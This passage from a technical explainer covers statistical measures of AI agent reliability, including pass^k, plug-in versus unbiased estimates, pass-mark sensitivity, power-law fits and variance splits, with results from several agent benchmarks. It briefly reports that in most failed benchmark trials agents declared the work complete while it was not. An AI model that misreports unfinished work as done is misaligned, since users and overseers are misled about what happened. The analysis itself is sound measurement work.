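| 9 | 26.8% | 20.0% | 43.0% |
| 10 | 10.7% | 100% | 100% |
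| Average | | 16.8% | 28.7% |

The unbiased estimate is 2.2% or lower in more than six experiments out of ten, and 100% in about one out of ten. Its average is correct only because the occasional 100% offsets the low values. For a single task, the root-mean-square error is about 30 percentage points with either method, so neither is much use.

The unbiased estimate is most useful when a benchmark has many tasks. Over 100 tasks like this one, its errors largely cancel, and the typical error of the average drops to about 3 points. The plug-in average stays about 12 points too high however many tasks there are.

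Agarwal and colleagues read the 2.2% as the chance that eight users in a row all have a good experience. The chance that any one user does is p, and the best estimate of p from these trials is 80%. The 2.2% is imprecise because, at the 95% confidence level, eight successes in ten are compatible with any p from about 0.49 to 0.94, so the chance of eight successes in a row could be anywhere from 0.3% to 63%. The reading also assumes that all eight users bring the same task. If their tasks differ, the chance that all are satisfied is the product of eight different values of p.

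Small counts affect AgentWorld's results too. Agarwal and colleagues ran a customer-support agent 16 times on each of 19 combinations of a task and a simulated personality, such as impatient or anxious. Twelve combinations had no failures, which gives an estimated pass^8 of 100%. Four had one failure, which lowers the estimate to 50% because half of all subsets of eight trials include the failed one. Three had two failures, which lowers it to 23%.

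The spread between users, from 23% to 100%, rests on only ten failures in 304 runs and could be due to chance. If every combination had the same p, about 97%, we would expect about eleven combinations with no failures, six with one and two with more, which is close to the actual counts of twelve, four and three. There may still be real differences between tasks, because half of the failures came from one task, checking whether a refund was allowed. The paper calls two other tasks perfectly reliable, and each succeeded in all 64 of its runs, but a task with p = 0.98 would have no failures in 64 runs about 27% of the time.

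### Counting tasks that pass every observed trial

Many benchmarks skip the subsets and report the share of tasks the model completed in every trial. This is the unbiased estimate for k = n, where there is only one subset to choose. It is easy to explain but makes poor use of the data, because a task with 19 successes in 20 trials counts the same as a task with none.

In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran each model 20 times on each of the 507 tasks in their benchmark, ThinkingBox-Bench. These are business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim. They argue that an estimate of zero for every task with fewer than 20 successes hardly separates models on difficult tasks, and they say they use the plug-in estimate instead. Grok-4.3, for example, did not pass any task all 20 times, but its plug-in pass^20 is 0.7%.

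The plug-in estimate is noticeably higher for some models than for others. The right-hand column is the number of tasks passed in all 20 trials, divided by 507.

| Model | Plug-in pass^20 | Tasks passed in all 20 trials |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 46.9% | 45.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30.6% | 25.2% |
| Kimi-K3 | 17.6% | 13.4% |

On about three quarters of the tasks, GPT-6 Astra passed either every trial or none, and the two methods agree on those tasks. GPT-5.4 had mixed results on many more tasks, and near-perfect records, such as 18 or 19 passes out of 20, inflate a plug-in estimate. Astra's lead over GPT-5.4 is therefore 16 points by the plug-in method and 20 by the other.

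The published results also seem to mix the methods. Li and colleagues report a pass^20 of 47.53% for Claude Opus 5, which is exactly the share of tasks it passed in all 20 trials (241 of 507). A plug-in value would almost certainly be higher, because Opus 5 passed some trials and failed others on another 160 tasks. Its true lead over Astra may therefore be somewhat larger than the published 0.6 points.

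Choosing a k well below n keeps the detail without the bias. With 20 trials, the unbiased estimate of pass^5 is above zero for every task with at least five successes.

### Where to set the pass mark

Both measures need a yes-or-no verdict on each trial, but some graders award partial credit. Someone then has to choose a pass mark, and pass^k depends on that choice.

*Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran agents three times on each task and counted the tasks they passed in all three trials. Each trial receives a score between 0 and 1 and passes at 0.75. If the agent breaks a safety rule, such as by emailing someone it wasn't authorised to contact, the score is 0. Otherwise, task completion makes up 80% of the score and recovery from tool errors makes up 20%.

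The main experiments included no injected tool errors, so the formula gave every trial full marks for recovery. A trial therefore passed if its completion score was at least (0.75 − 0.2)/0.8, or about 0.69. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest pass^3 on 199 workflow and dialogue tasks, at 70.4%, but some of those successes may have left almost a third of the weighted requirements unmet.

To see how much the pass mark affected the ranking of models, Ye and colleagues recalculated pass^3 with other pass marks and compared the new rankings with the original. They used Kendall's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and falls as more pairs of models swap places.

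| Pass mark | Correlation with the ranking at 0.75 |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 0.65 | 0.87 |
| 0.70 | 0.89 |
| 0.80 | 0.93 |
| 0.85 | 0.82 |
| 0.90 | 0.74 |

Fourteen models form 91 pairs, so a correlation of 0.93 corresponds to about three swapped pairs and 0.74 to about twelve. The ranking is fairly stable under small changes in the pass mark, but a user who needs nearly complete work could reasonably prefer a different model from the one that leads at 0.75. The correlations measure only the order of the models. A stricter pass mark can lower each model's pass^3 but cannot raise it, so the percentages mean little unless the pass mark is stated.

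Claw-Eval also shows that tool faults can lower pass^3 much more than pass@3. In a separate experiment, Ye and colleagues randomly made tool calls return errors or stall. When 60% of calls were affected, Claude Opus 4.6's pass^3 on the workflow tasks fell from 70.8% to 56.5%, while its pass@3 fell by only about four points. They conclude that such faults mainly reduce consistency and leave peak capability intact.

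The arithmetic alone would produce much of this pattern. If faults reduce p from 1 to 0.9 on some task, the chance of three successes in three trials drops to 72.9%, but the chance of at least one is still 99.9%. A modest fall in the average success rate therefore lowers the first measure much more than the second. Reporting the average success rate next to both would show how much of the change is due to more failures overall.

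### Asking for most trials to succeed

Some uses can tolerate an occasional failure but not frequent ones. For these, *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?*, a 2024 paper, proposes G-Pass@k, the chance that at least a chosen share of k trials succeeds. Multiply the share by k and round up to get m, the number of successes required. The estimate again counts subsets, now adding up those with m or more successes:

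$$\sum_{j=m}^{k} \frac{\binom{c}{j}\binom{n-c}{k-j}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The first factor in the numerator counts the ways to choose j successes, and the second counts the ways to fill the remaining places with failures. The formula reduces to the estimate of pass^k when m = k and to the estimate of pass@k when m = 1.

For the agent with eight successes in ten trials, 28 of the 45 subsets of eight trials contain both failures, 16 contain one and 1 contains none. The estimated chance of at least seven successes in eight is therefore 17/45, or 38%, compared with 2.2% for all eight. The estimated chance of at least six is 100%, because no subset can contain more than two failures. If p is 0.8, the true values are 50% for at least seven and 80% for at least six, so estimating this measure also takes many more than ten trials when k is eight.

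When a question has a single correct answer, a system can ask the model the question k times and return the most common answer. This vote is correct whenever more than half of the k answers are correct, so G-Pass@k with a required share above one half is a lower bound on how often voting gives the correct answer.

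## How success in every trial falls as trials are added

For a single task with success rate p, each added trial multiplies the chance of succeeding in every trial by p. At p = 0.9, that chance is 59% over five trials, 35% over ten and 12% over twenty. A benchmark's pass^k averages these chances over tasks that differ in difficulty, so it falls more slowly than the average success rate suggests and may stop falling altogether.

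### From one task to a benchmark

For the three earlier tasks with p = 1, 0.8 and 0, pass^k is (1 + 0.8^k)/3. A second system with p = 0.6 on every task has the same average success rate, but its pass^k is 0.6^k.

| Trials (k) | Tasks with p = 1, 0.8 and 0 | Every task with p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 2 | 54.7% | 36.0% |
| 5 | 44.3% | 7.8% |
| 10 | 36.9% | 0.6% |
| 20 | 33.7% | 0.004% |

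The first system's curve levels off at one third because one of its three tasks never fails. In general, p^k shrinks to zero for any p below 1 and stays at 1 for p = 1, so pass^k levels off at the share of tasks with p = 1.

Differences between tasks can only raise pass^k above the average success rate to the power k. To see why, write μ for the average success rate. The curve x^k is convex, so it never dips below its tangent at μ:

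$$p^k \;\ge\; \mu^k + k\mu^{k-1}(p-\mu)$$

The last term averages to zero over tasks because p − μ does, which leaves E[p^k] ≥ μ^k. For k of 2 or more, the two sides are equal only if every task has the same p. Since p^k is never larger than p, pass^k cannot exceed μ, and it equals μ when every task either always succeeds or always fails.

The curve flattens because a run of successes is evidence that the task is easy. If someone picks one of the three tasks at random, the first trial succeeds with probability 60%. After five successes in a row, the task is probably the one with p = 1, so the next trial succeeds with probability 95%, even though the system hasn't improved.

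### The first measured curve, from τ-bench

Yao and colleagues published the first pass^k curve in 2024, using τ-bench. The benchmark has 115 tasks in an online shop with 500 customers and 1,000 orders, and 50 at an airline with 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The shop's agent has a written policy to follow and 15 tools, seven of which change the database. The software enforces some of the rules, such as by rejecting a payment method that is not in the customer's profile. The agent must apply others itself, such as how many bags a passenger may check for free.

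GPT-4 plays the customer, following instructions that the agent cannot see. GPT-4 sees the conversation but not the agent's tool calls. Yao and colleagues wrote the instructions so that only one end state of the database is correct. If they had left out the customer's preferred payment method, for example, the simulated customer might have chosen different methods in different trials, which would have changed the correct end state.

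In the main runs, GPT-4o succeeded in 61.2% of trials in the shop and 35.2% at the airline. Its pass^8 in the shop was just under 25%. If every shop task had the same 61.2% chance of success, pass^8 would have been 0.612⁸, or 2%. An average of 61.2% is compatible with any pass^8 from 2% to 61.2%, so pass^8 can't be calculated from the average alone. GPT-4o is long outdated, but the same arithmetic applies to any model.

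One of the failures shows how a task's p can fall between 0 and 1. The shop's policy allows only one exchange per order, so the agent has to find out all the items the customer wants to exchange first. When a customer wanted to exchange two items, the agent exchanged one immediately and could no longer exchange the other. An agent that only sometimes asks about further items first will pass such a task in some trials and fail it in others.

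Yao and colleagues sorted 36 failed shop conversations by cause. In 55% of them, the agent filled in a tool call wrongly or gave the customer wrong or incomplete information. It took the wrong kind of action in 25%, as in the exchange above, and completed only part of the request in 19%. Tasks that required more changes to the database failed more often.

### Twenty trials of 507 business tasks

Li and colleagues measured a longer curve, running each of the 507 tasks in ThinkingBox-Bench 20 times. The tasks belong to five invented organisations: an online shop, a hotel-booking company, a car insurer, a bank's internal IT desk, and a consulting firm's IT and HR desk. Li and colleagues modelled them on confidential support cases but made up all the names and records. Each task at the bank takes 3 to 12 actions, and the policy is about 3,400 words long.

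GPT-5.4-mini plays the customer, at temperature 0.3. It is prompted to answer only what the agent asks and never to invent facts, though it doesn't always comply. A program then compares the final database with the correct one, and any missing, wrong or extra change counts as a failure. In 30 of the tasks, GPT-5.4-mini also checks the agent's final message.

In August 2026, Li and colleagues reported GPT-5.4 as the best model. It succeeded in 65.36% of trials but passed only 128 of 507 tasks (25.25%) in all 20 trials. The plug-in estimate of that share, from the same trials, is 30.62%. Both percentages are far above 0.6536²⁰, which is 0.02%.

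A later version of the paper adds Claude Opus 5, which succeeded in 66.50% of trials, about one percentage point more than GPT-5.4 and within the margin of error. Yet Opus 5 passed 241 tasks in all 20 trials, nearly twice as many as GPT-5.4.

Differences between the five organisations explain very little of GPT-5.4's result. Its average success rate ranged from 54.6% at the consulting firm to 76.3% in the shop. If p were the same for every task within an organisation, GPT-5.4's pass^20 over the whole benchmark would be only about 0.1%. Most of the variation in p must therefore be between tasks within the same organisation, so a developer who knows only the type of request can't tell whether the agent handles that request reliably.

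A user often couldn't tell from the conversation that a trial had failed, and so wouldn't know to retry. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed trials by 12 models. In 85% of them, the agent declared the work complete and asked no further question, and in 81% it had also called a tool that changes records.

In 477 of the tasks, the grader checks only the database, so an agent that makes the right change and then misinforms the customer still passes. Server errors count as failures, which can lower the measured p for reasons unrelated to the model.

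Part of the gap between GPT-5.4 and Opus 5 may also come from unsupported claims by the simulated customer. Two language models judged that 10.4% of the customer's replies to GPT-5.4 contained such claims, compared with 1.7% of its replies to Opus 5. These rates are uncertain because human reviewers agreed with the judges much less often when the judges found an unsupported claim than when they found a reply sound. Even occasional invented facts can affect the results, because a model that fails one trial as a result no longer succeeds in all 20.

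### A formula for the whole curve

To calculate pass^k for any k, we need to know how p is distributed over tasks. In the simplest case, p is uniformly distributed from 0 to 1, so the average success rate is 50% and pass^k is 1/(k + 1). Ten trials all succeed 9.1% of the time, compared with 0.1% if every task had p = 0.5.

The beta distribution generalises this with two positive numbers, a and b, that set its shape. Its density at p is proportional to

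$$p^{\,a-1}(1-p)^{\,b-1}$$

Setting a = b = 1 gives the uniform distribution. The density rises steeply near p = 0 when a is below 1 and near p = 1 when b is below 1. When both are below 1, the density is higher near the two ends than in between, and reducing a and b further increases the share of tasks that almost always fail or almost always succeed.

The average success rate is a/(a + b). Averaging p^k over the distribution gives a product:

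$$E[p^k] = \frac{a}{a+b}\cdot\frac{a+1}{a+b+1}\cdots\frac{a+k-1}{a+b+k-1}$$

Each factor is the chance that the next trial succeeds, given that all earlier trials of the same task did. The factors move closer to 1 as the run gets longer, which is the flattening described earlier. For large k, the product is approximately

$$E[p^k] \approx \frac{\Gamma(a+b)}{\Gamma(a)}\,k^{-b}$$

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. A curve of the form k^(−b) is called a power law. Doubling k multiplies it by the same factor, 2^(−b), wherever on the curve one starts. Doubling k for a single task squares the chance of an unbroken run, which soon makes it tiny.

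Two published numbers are enough to determine a and b. For GPT-5.4, an average of 65.36% and a pass^20 of 25.25% give a ≈ 0.665 and b ≈ 0.352. Pass^k is then about 0.73 × k^(−0.35), so it falls by about 22% each time k doubles.

A formula with two adjustable numbers will always match two data points, so testing it requires other data. One test of the beta distribution is to compare the predicted and actual numbers of tasks that a model failed in all 20 trials.

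| Model | a | b | Predicted tasks with no success | Actual tasks with no success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.208 | 0.105 | 86 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.665 | 0.352 | 27 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.103 | 0.074 | 149 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 0.758 | 0.563 | 29 | 31 |

The prediction is close for Astra and Kimi-K3 but about 20 tasks too low for the other two. One possible reason is that some tasks have p = 0 exactly, because the model cannot do them or they are faulty. A beta distribution can put many tasks near zero but none exactly at zero.

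The fit for GPT-5.4 also predicts a pass^5 of about 40%. Li and colleagues' other figures limit what the unbiased estimate can be. GPT-5.4 had mixed results on 334 tasks, and its success counts on those tasks must produce both the reported average and the reported plug-in estimate. Counts that do so give a pass^5 between about 37% and 49%. The predicted 40% is within that range, whereas 0.6536⁵, or 12%, is far below it. This test is loose, and the true value may be somewhat higher than 40%, because the fit predicts too few tasks with 18 or 19 successes.

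The table also shows that pass^k can fall at very different rates for models with similar average success rates. Astra averages 58.3% and Kimi-K3 57.4%, but b is about 0.07 for Astra and 0.56 for Kimi-K3. When k doubles, Astra loses about 5% of its pass^k and Kimi-K3 loses about a third.

### The same argument for pass@k

This explanation of the power law originated in work on pass@k. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown and colleagues had models attempt mathematics and coding problems many times and found that the negative logarithm of pass@k fell as a power of k. When pass@k is close to 1, this quantity nearly equals the share of problems still unsolved.

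That was surprising because the chance of failing k times on a single problem is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially, faster than any power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, checked the individual curves for Pythia models, a family of small open models, on 128 mathematics problems. Each problem's curve fell exponentially, and only the average followed a power law. A small group of problems with very low p dominated the average because they remained unsolved long after the model had solved the rest.

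They also proved that if the density of p near zero is approximately C·p^(b−1), then for large k the negative logarithm of pass@k is approximately CΓ(b)·k^(−b). Under mild conditions the converse also holds, so a power law in pass@k implies a density of that form near zero.

The same result holds for pass^k with success and failure swapped, so pass^k depends on the tasks with p near 1. If a task fails with probability f = 1 − p, its chance of succeeding in all k trials is (1 − f)^k, or about e^(−kf) when f is small. This chance is close to 1 if f is well below 1/k and close to 0 if f is well above it. So pass^k is roughly the share of tasks that fail less often than once in k trials. If the density of f near zero is proportional to f^(b−1), that share is proportional to k^(−b).

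When k is large, only tasks with a per-trial success rate p near 1 contribute much to pass^k. If an update raises p from 0.3 to 0.6 on many tasks, the average success rate improves a lot, but pass^20 hardly changes, since 0.6²⁰ is about 0.004%. Raising p from 0.95 to 0.99 on a task increases its chance of 20 successes in 20 trials from 36% to 82%.

The power law disappears if no task has p near 1. Schaeffer and colleagues show that pass@k approaches 1 exponentially when every problem's p is above some minimum. Similarly, pass^k falls at least exponentially when every p is below some maximum less than 1. If the best task has p = 0.9, pass^k can't exceed 0.9^k, which is 0.5% at k = 50. If a group of tasks has p = 1, the curve levels off above zero instead of following a power law.

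Schaeffer and colleagues also note that n trials cannot measure a p between 0 and 1/n. They therefore fit a distribution to the number of successes on each problem and calculate the power law from it, instead of drawing a line through the measured pass@k values. On artificial data with a known exponent, this reduced the relative error about tenfold. The same method would suit pass^k. With the success counts of all 507 tasks, it would use much more information than the two numbers used for the fits above. But the artificial data was generated to follow a power law, so the result doesn't show that real tasks follow one.

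### When trials are not independent

The formula p^k holds only if trials of the same task are independent and all have the same probability of success, p. Yao and colleagues built both conditions into their definition of pass^k, but actual trials may violate either one.

Stored outputs are the simplest way for trials to stop being independent. If a server saves each response and returns it whenever the same request arrives again, every trial repeats the result of the first, and pass^k equals the average success rate for every k. Each task would have either 0 or 20 successes in 20 trials. A perfectly consistent model would produce the same pattern, so the success counts alone aren't enough to detect the mistake.

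Changes left over from earlier trials can have a similar effect. In τ-bench's shop, a customer can return a delivered order only once. If nobody reset the database after a successful trial, the next agent could pass the database check without doing anything. In other tasks, these changes could block the correct action and make later trials fail. An agent with a memory of earlier attempts might also learn from a failure, which would make p rise from trial to trial.

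Li and colleagues guard against this by restoring the starting database before every trial and giving each trial its own session with the tools. They require that no two trials of a task share records, stored tool results or side effects. It is harder to keep trials from sharing hardware. Their test counts server errors as failures, so a short outage that hits several trials of one task would make them fail together.

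The model itself can change between trials, for instance when a provider updates it. Suppose a provider splits traffic equally between two versions, one with p = 0.9 on a certain task and the other with p = 0.5. If each trial goes to a version at random, five trials all succeed 16.8% of the time (0.7⁵). If all five go to the same version, they all succeed 31.1% of the time ((0.9⁵ + 0.5⁵)/2). The average success rate is 70% in both cases.

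Switching versions halfway through the trials makes success in every trial less likely than the average success rate would suggest. If one version succeeds 90% of the time and the other 50%, one trial on each has a 45% chance of succeeding both times, compared with 49% for two trials at the average rate of 70%. Milletarì and Kundu avoid these complications by assuming a fixed model, harness and environment, and leave dependent trials to future work.

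Developers can use the order of the results to partly check whether trials are independent and p stays the same. If so, a task with ten successes in 20 trials should have about five in each half. Running the halves on different days and comparing them over many tasks would reveal an update or an outage. This comparison wouldn't reveal stored outputs that are reused throughout the test, so developers have to rule those out by inspecting the software.

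### Beyond the trials measured

A company may handle the same kind of request thousands of times, but benchmarks seldom run more than 20 trials per task. Extending the curve to larger k requires an assumption about tasks that never failed in the test. Milletarì and Kundu note that 20 successes in 20 trials do not prove that the chance of success in each trial, p, is 1. When p is 0.966, all 20 trials succeed half the time.

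GPT-5.4 passed all 20 trials on 128 tasks, which is compatible with very different success rates over more trials. The table compares three assumptions: the beta fit; about 156 tasks with p = 0.99, of which 128 would be expected to pass all 20 trials; and p = 1 for the 128 tasks. The last two assume that no other task passes all k trials at the values of k shown.

| Trials (k) | Beta fit | About 156 tasks with p = 0.99 | 128 tasks with p = 1 |
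|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 100 | 14% | 11% | 25% |
| 1,000 | 6% | 0.001% | 25% |

All three agree at k = 20, but by k = 1,000 they range from one task in four to almost none. Adding tasks would not settle which is right, because with 20 trials per task, even unlimited tasks would give only the averages of p, p² and so on up to p²⁰. Different distributions of p can share all of these averages and still differ at k = 1,000. Distinguishing a task that fails once in a hundred trials from one that never fails requires more trials on the tasks that have not yet failed.

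## How random outputs and varied inputs combine in a failure rate

A benchmark repeats a fixed set of tasks, but a system in use receives changing requests. A request may fail because the model happened to sample a bad output, even though it usually handles that request, or because the model handles that request badly every time. The two causes can produce the same failure rate, but they affect users differently and need different remedies.

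### The average over the inputs that arrive

Let x stand for an input, meaning the exact text a user sends together with any files and records the system works on. Two wordings of the same request are two inputs. Each input has its own success probability p(x), so a run on it fails with probability 1 − p(x). The failure rate in use, F, is the average of this over the inputs that arrive:

$$F = E_x\left[\,1 - p(x)\,\right]$$

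Sampling affects p(x), the chance of success on a given input. The average over x then adds the effect of varied inputs.

Frequent inputs count for more in this average, whereas a benchmark usually counts every task equally. On a benchmark of the three earlier tasks, with p = 1, 0.8 and 0, the model has a failure rate of 40%. If 90% of real requests are like the first task, 9% like the second and 1% like the third, the same model fails on 0.09 × 0.2 + 0.01, or 2.8%, of requests. If the first and third shares are swapped, it fails on 91.8%.

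### Splitting the variance

Suppose a random input arrives, the system runs once, and the result is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Write μ for the average success rate, 1 − F. The variance of the result is μ(1 − μ), and it has two parts:

$$\mu(1-\mu) = E\left[p(1-p)\right] + \mathrm{Var}(p)$$

The within-task part, E[p(1 − p)], comes from output randomness and is zero if each input either always succeeds or always fails. The between-task part, Var(p), comes from input randomness and is zero if every input has the same p. Adding the two parts confirms the formula. The within-task part equals μ − E[p²] and the between-task part equals E[p²] − μ², so the E[p²] terms cancel, leaving μ − μ².

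The intraclass correlation is the between-task variance divided by the total variance. It is also the correlation between the outcomes of two runs on the same randomly chosen task. It ranges from 0, where knowing the first run's outcome doesn't help predict the second's, to 1, where the two outcomes are always the same.

Separating the between-task and within-task parts of the variance requires at least two runs per input. Two runs give an estimate of pass^2, which equals E[p²]. The between-task part is then pass^2 − μ², and the within-task part is μ − pass^2. Adding more inputs with one run each doesn't help, because the total variance depends only on μ.

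### Two systems that each fail 1% of the time

System A always fails on 1% of inputs and never fails on the rest. System B fails 1% of the time on every input. Both have a failure rate of 1% and a total variance of 0.0099, but all of A's variance is between inputs, while all of B's is between repeated trials on the same input.

The difference appears when inputs repeat. If N inputs arrive independently and the system runs each one r times, the chance of no failures is (E[p^r])^N. The table shows three ways to divide 100 runs among inputs.

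| 100 runs | No failure, system A | No failure, system B |
|---|---|---|
| One input, 100 times | 99.0% | 36.6% |
| Ten inputs, 10 times each | 90.4% | 36.6% |
| 100 inputs, once each | 36.6% | 36.6% |

A company that never receives the same input twice can't distinguish the systems by counting failures, but customers who repeat a request can. Suppose 100 customers each have a different request and send it once a day for 100 days. With system A, about one customer gets a failure every day and the rest never get one. With system B, about 63 customers get at least one failure, but none gets many.

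Retries also separate the two. Suppose a checker catches every failure and the system then tries the same input once more. A request now fails only if both runs fail, which happens with probability

$$E\left[(1-p)^2\right] = F^2 + \mathrm{Var}(p)$$

For system A this is 0.0001 + 0.0099 = 0.01, so it still fails 1% of the time. For system B it is 0.0001, so it fails only 0.01% of the time. A retry removes almost all failures caused by random outputs, but none caused by inputs the model can't handle.

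Most real systems fail both because outputs are random and because some inputs are harder than others. For example, a system might always fail on 0.5% of inputs and fail on the others about 0.5% of the time. Its failure rate is about 1%, and its pass^100 is about 60%. Checking each output and retrying failures once halves the failure rate to about 0.5%. Further retries would hardly help, because nearly all the remaining failures are on inputs where the system always fails.

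System A is easier to debug because its failures recur whenever a developer reruns the input, and an input that succeeds once will always succeed. With system B, a failed input will probably succeed when the developer tries it again, and a successful test is little help in predicting the next run. But a developer of system A has to find the bad inputs, and 100 randomly chosen test inputs will include none of them 36.6% of the time.

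### The split for GPT-6 Astra on everyday tasks

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) includes enough figures to calculate the split for a current model. The benchmark has 100 everyday tasks, such as picking a restaurant for a group of friends or replying to a clinic about an appointment. Each comes with a folder of realistic files, some outdated or contradictory. GPT-6 Astra attempted every task three times for each combination of five harnesses and three levels of reasoning effort, giving 1,500 groups of three attempts.

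Astra succeeded in 62.5% of attempts. At least one attempt succeeded in 75.1% of the groups of three, and all three succeeded in 48.8%. So no attempt succeeded in 24.9% of groups, and the remaining 26.3% had mixed results. For the average to be 62.5%, two attempts must have succeeded in 14.8% of groups and one in 11.5%.

Counting successful pairs of attempts, as in the earlier estimates, now gives pass^2:

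| Successes in three attempts | Share of groups | Share of pairs that both succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 48.8% | 100% |
| 2 | 14.8% | 33.3% |
| 1 | 11.5% | 0% |
| 0 | 24.9% | 0% |
| Average | | 53.7% |

E[p²] is about 0.537. The between-task variance is 0.5373 − 0.3906, or 0.147, and the within-task variance is 0.6250 − 0.5373, or 0.088. The intraclass correlation is about 0.63, so a little under two thirds of the variance comes from differences between tasks and the rest from differences between runs of the same task.

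After Astra succeeds on a task, a second attempt at the same task succeeds 86% of the time (0.537/0.625), compared with 23% after a failure (0.088/0.375). Checking each answer and retrying failures once would raise the success rate from 62.5% to about 71%. If every task had p = 0.625, the same procedure would raise it to 86%.

The 0.147 also includes some variation between harnesses and effort levels, because each group has its own combination of the two. Astra's average ranged from 53.7% in Claude Code at low effort to 66.7% in several other combinations, but the variance of these 15 averages is only about 0.002. The between-task variance is therefore still about 0.145 on average for someone who always uses the same harness and effort level.

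A task can still be harder in one harness than in another. In the restaurant task, the user asks for a recommendation and the names of the files that determined the budget and timing. In Codex, OpenAI's harness, eight of GPT-6.1 Sol's nine attempts failed only because the model left out file names, compared with one of nine in OpenClaw.

A harness can also change how much of a model's failure rate comes from random outputs rather than varied inputs, even when the average success rate barely changes. Gemini 4 Carbon succeeded in 54.6% of attempts in a harness called Pi and in 54.1% in Claude Code. All three attempts succeeded on 41.7% of tasks in Pi but on only 33.3% in Claude Code.

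Part of the within-task variance comes from the grader. GPT-6.1 Sol judged 90 of the 100 tasks, and a run had to meet every requirement to pass. Koc and colleagues had 40 unchanged submissions judged repeatedly, and six received both a pass and a fail. 0.088 is therefore probably too high an estimate of Astra's own output randomness, though 40 submissions are too few to tell by how much.

Astra's 37.5% failure rate also isn't its failure rate in everyday use, even though the tasks are based on real requests. Koc and colleagues grouped more than 10 million requests to AI assistants by similarity and used a language model to describe a typical scenario for each of 233 large groups. Developers then built tasks from these scenarios. The benchmark counts its 100 tasks equally, but some kinds of request are far more common than others. Its grading is also all-or-nothing. In the restaurant task,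 522 of 531 attempts across all models chose the right restaurant, but only 152 passed. Many users would have been satisfied with the 370 attempts that chose the right restaurant but failed.

### Rewording the request

Between-task variance includes differences between wordings of the same request. Suppose 80% of users word a request in a way that always works, and 20% use a wording that works half the time. The request succeeds 90% of the time overall. Of the total variance of 0.09, output randomness accounts for 0.05 and the difference between wordings for 0.04. A developer who tests only the common wording will measure a 100% success rate, however many trials they run.

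The wording also affects how much a retry helps. If the system retries a failed request in the same words, success rises from 90% to 95%, because every failure came from the wording that works half the time. If it instead draws a new wording from the same mix, success rises to 99%. New words can help even where retrying the same words cannot, provided the failure depends on the wording and not on the underlying problem.

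*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) was an early attempt to measure how wording affects agents. The tasks included booking a meeting and finding the cheapest flight. A program checked the final state of the calendar or reservation system, so an agent could take any route to the right result. Light rewording replaced words with synonyms, changed date formats and reordered conditions. Medium rewording also paraphrased the request, added irrelevant details and inserted corrections partway through.

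Agents based on Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded in 96.9% of runs with the original requests and 88.1% at the medium level. For GPT-4o, the rate fell from 95.0% to 88.8%. Irrelevant details and corrections also make a request harder, so these drops overstate the effect of wording alone.

The study is also small, with 20 tasks and 8 runs of each task per model at each level of rewording, half of them with deliberately faulty tools. The drop in Gemini's success rate amounts to a change from 5 to 19 failures in 160 runs, and two tasks that failed every time after rewording would be enough to produce it. Both models are now several generations old, so the result is best read as evidence that wording can matter, but it doesn't show how large the effect is in current systems.

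### Families of simple questions

Google DeepMind's *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test of the same kind on simpler material. The test has 544 prompts that most people find easy, in 136 families of four closely related prompts. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The test uses no tools or conversation, so the harness and simulated user cannot add variation.

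The exam's main measure, family pass^4, requires a model to succeed in all four runs of each of four related prompts, for a total of 16 successes. The more lenient measure, family pass@4, gives credit for succeeding within several attempts.

The five best of 18 models succeeded in 96% to 98% of single trials and reached 100% on family pass@4, but their family pass^4 averaged 85.8% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between the two family measures ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. Kelly and colleagues highlight a comparison of 12 models, which all scored at least 98.5% on family pass@4, although the weakest had a family pass^4 of 18.6%.

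These scores can be used to check roughly whether failures come from random outputs or varied inputs. If a model succeeded 97% of the time on every prompt, like system B, it would get 16 successes in a row only 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). The best models get 16 in a row much more often than that, so their failures must be concentrated on certain prompts.

The failures are not fully concentrated in particular prompts, however. The lowest family pass^4 among the top five models is 80.5%, and that model failed at most 4.5% of single trials, allowing for rounding. If every prompt either always succeeded or always failed, as in system A, at most 24 of the 544 prompts would fail. Even if each were in a different family, only 24 of the 136 families would contain a failure, and family pass^4 would be at least 82%. The actual score is lower, so some prompts must fail on some runs and succeed on others.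 Family pass^4 also can't be based on a single run of each prompt, because by the same calculation that would give at least 82%.

Of the wrong answers, 73% involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped far less than on text. A user who sends only text gives the model a different mix of inputs from the exam's, so they will probably see a lower failure rate.

Kelly and colleagues chose the exam's prompts partly because models fail them, which is another reason the exam's failure rates do not measure how often models fail in ordinary use. They began with failures that people had shared on social media and used these to define 23 simple abilities, 20 of which appear in the final exam. They then wrote new prompts, called seeds, and ran each one four times on each of five models available in May and June 2026. A seed qualified only if at least one of its 20 runs failed. Reviewers also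 had to agree that the task was easy to explain and solvable without expertise, and that a failure by a leading model would look absurd.

This filter greatly favours difficult prompts. If all five models succeed on a seed 99% of the time, the chance of at least one failure in 20 runs is 18%, so the filter usually rejects it. If they succeed 80% of the time, the chance rises to 99%. Ordinary requests are not filtered this way, and most are probably more like the rejected seeds.

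Later versions may have the same bias, because Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* invites the public to submit everyday questions that current models still get wrong. This is a sensible way to keep a benchmark difficult, but the average then measures performance on known weak spots. Comparing single trials with family pass^4 is more informative, because it shows that a model can answer nearly every prompt correctly on most tries and still be unreliable on one family in seven.

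### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

A failure that happens once in a million requests will almost never appear in a test of 1,000, but a service with millions of requests a day will probably produce it daily. If n inputs arrive and the system runs each one once, the chance of at least one failure is

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i)$$

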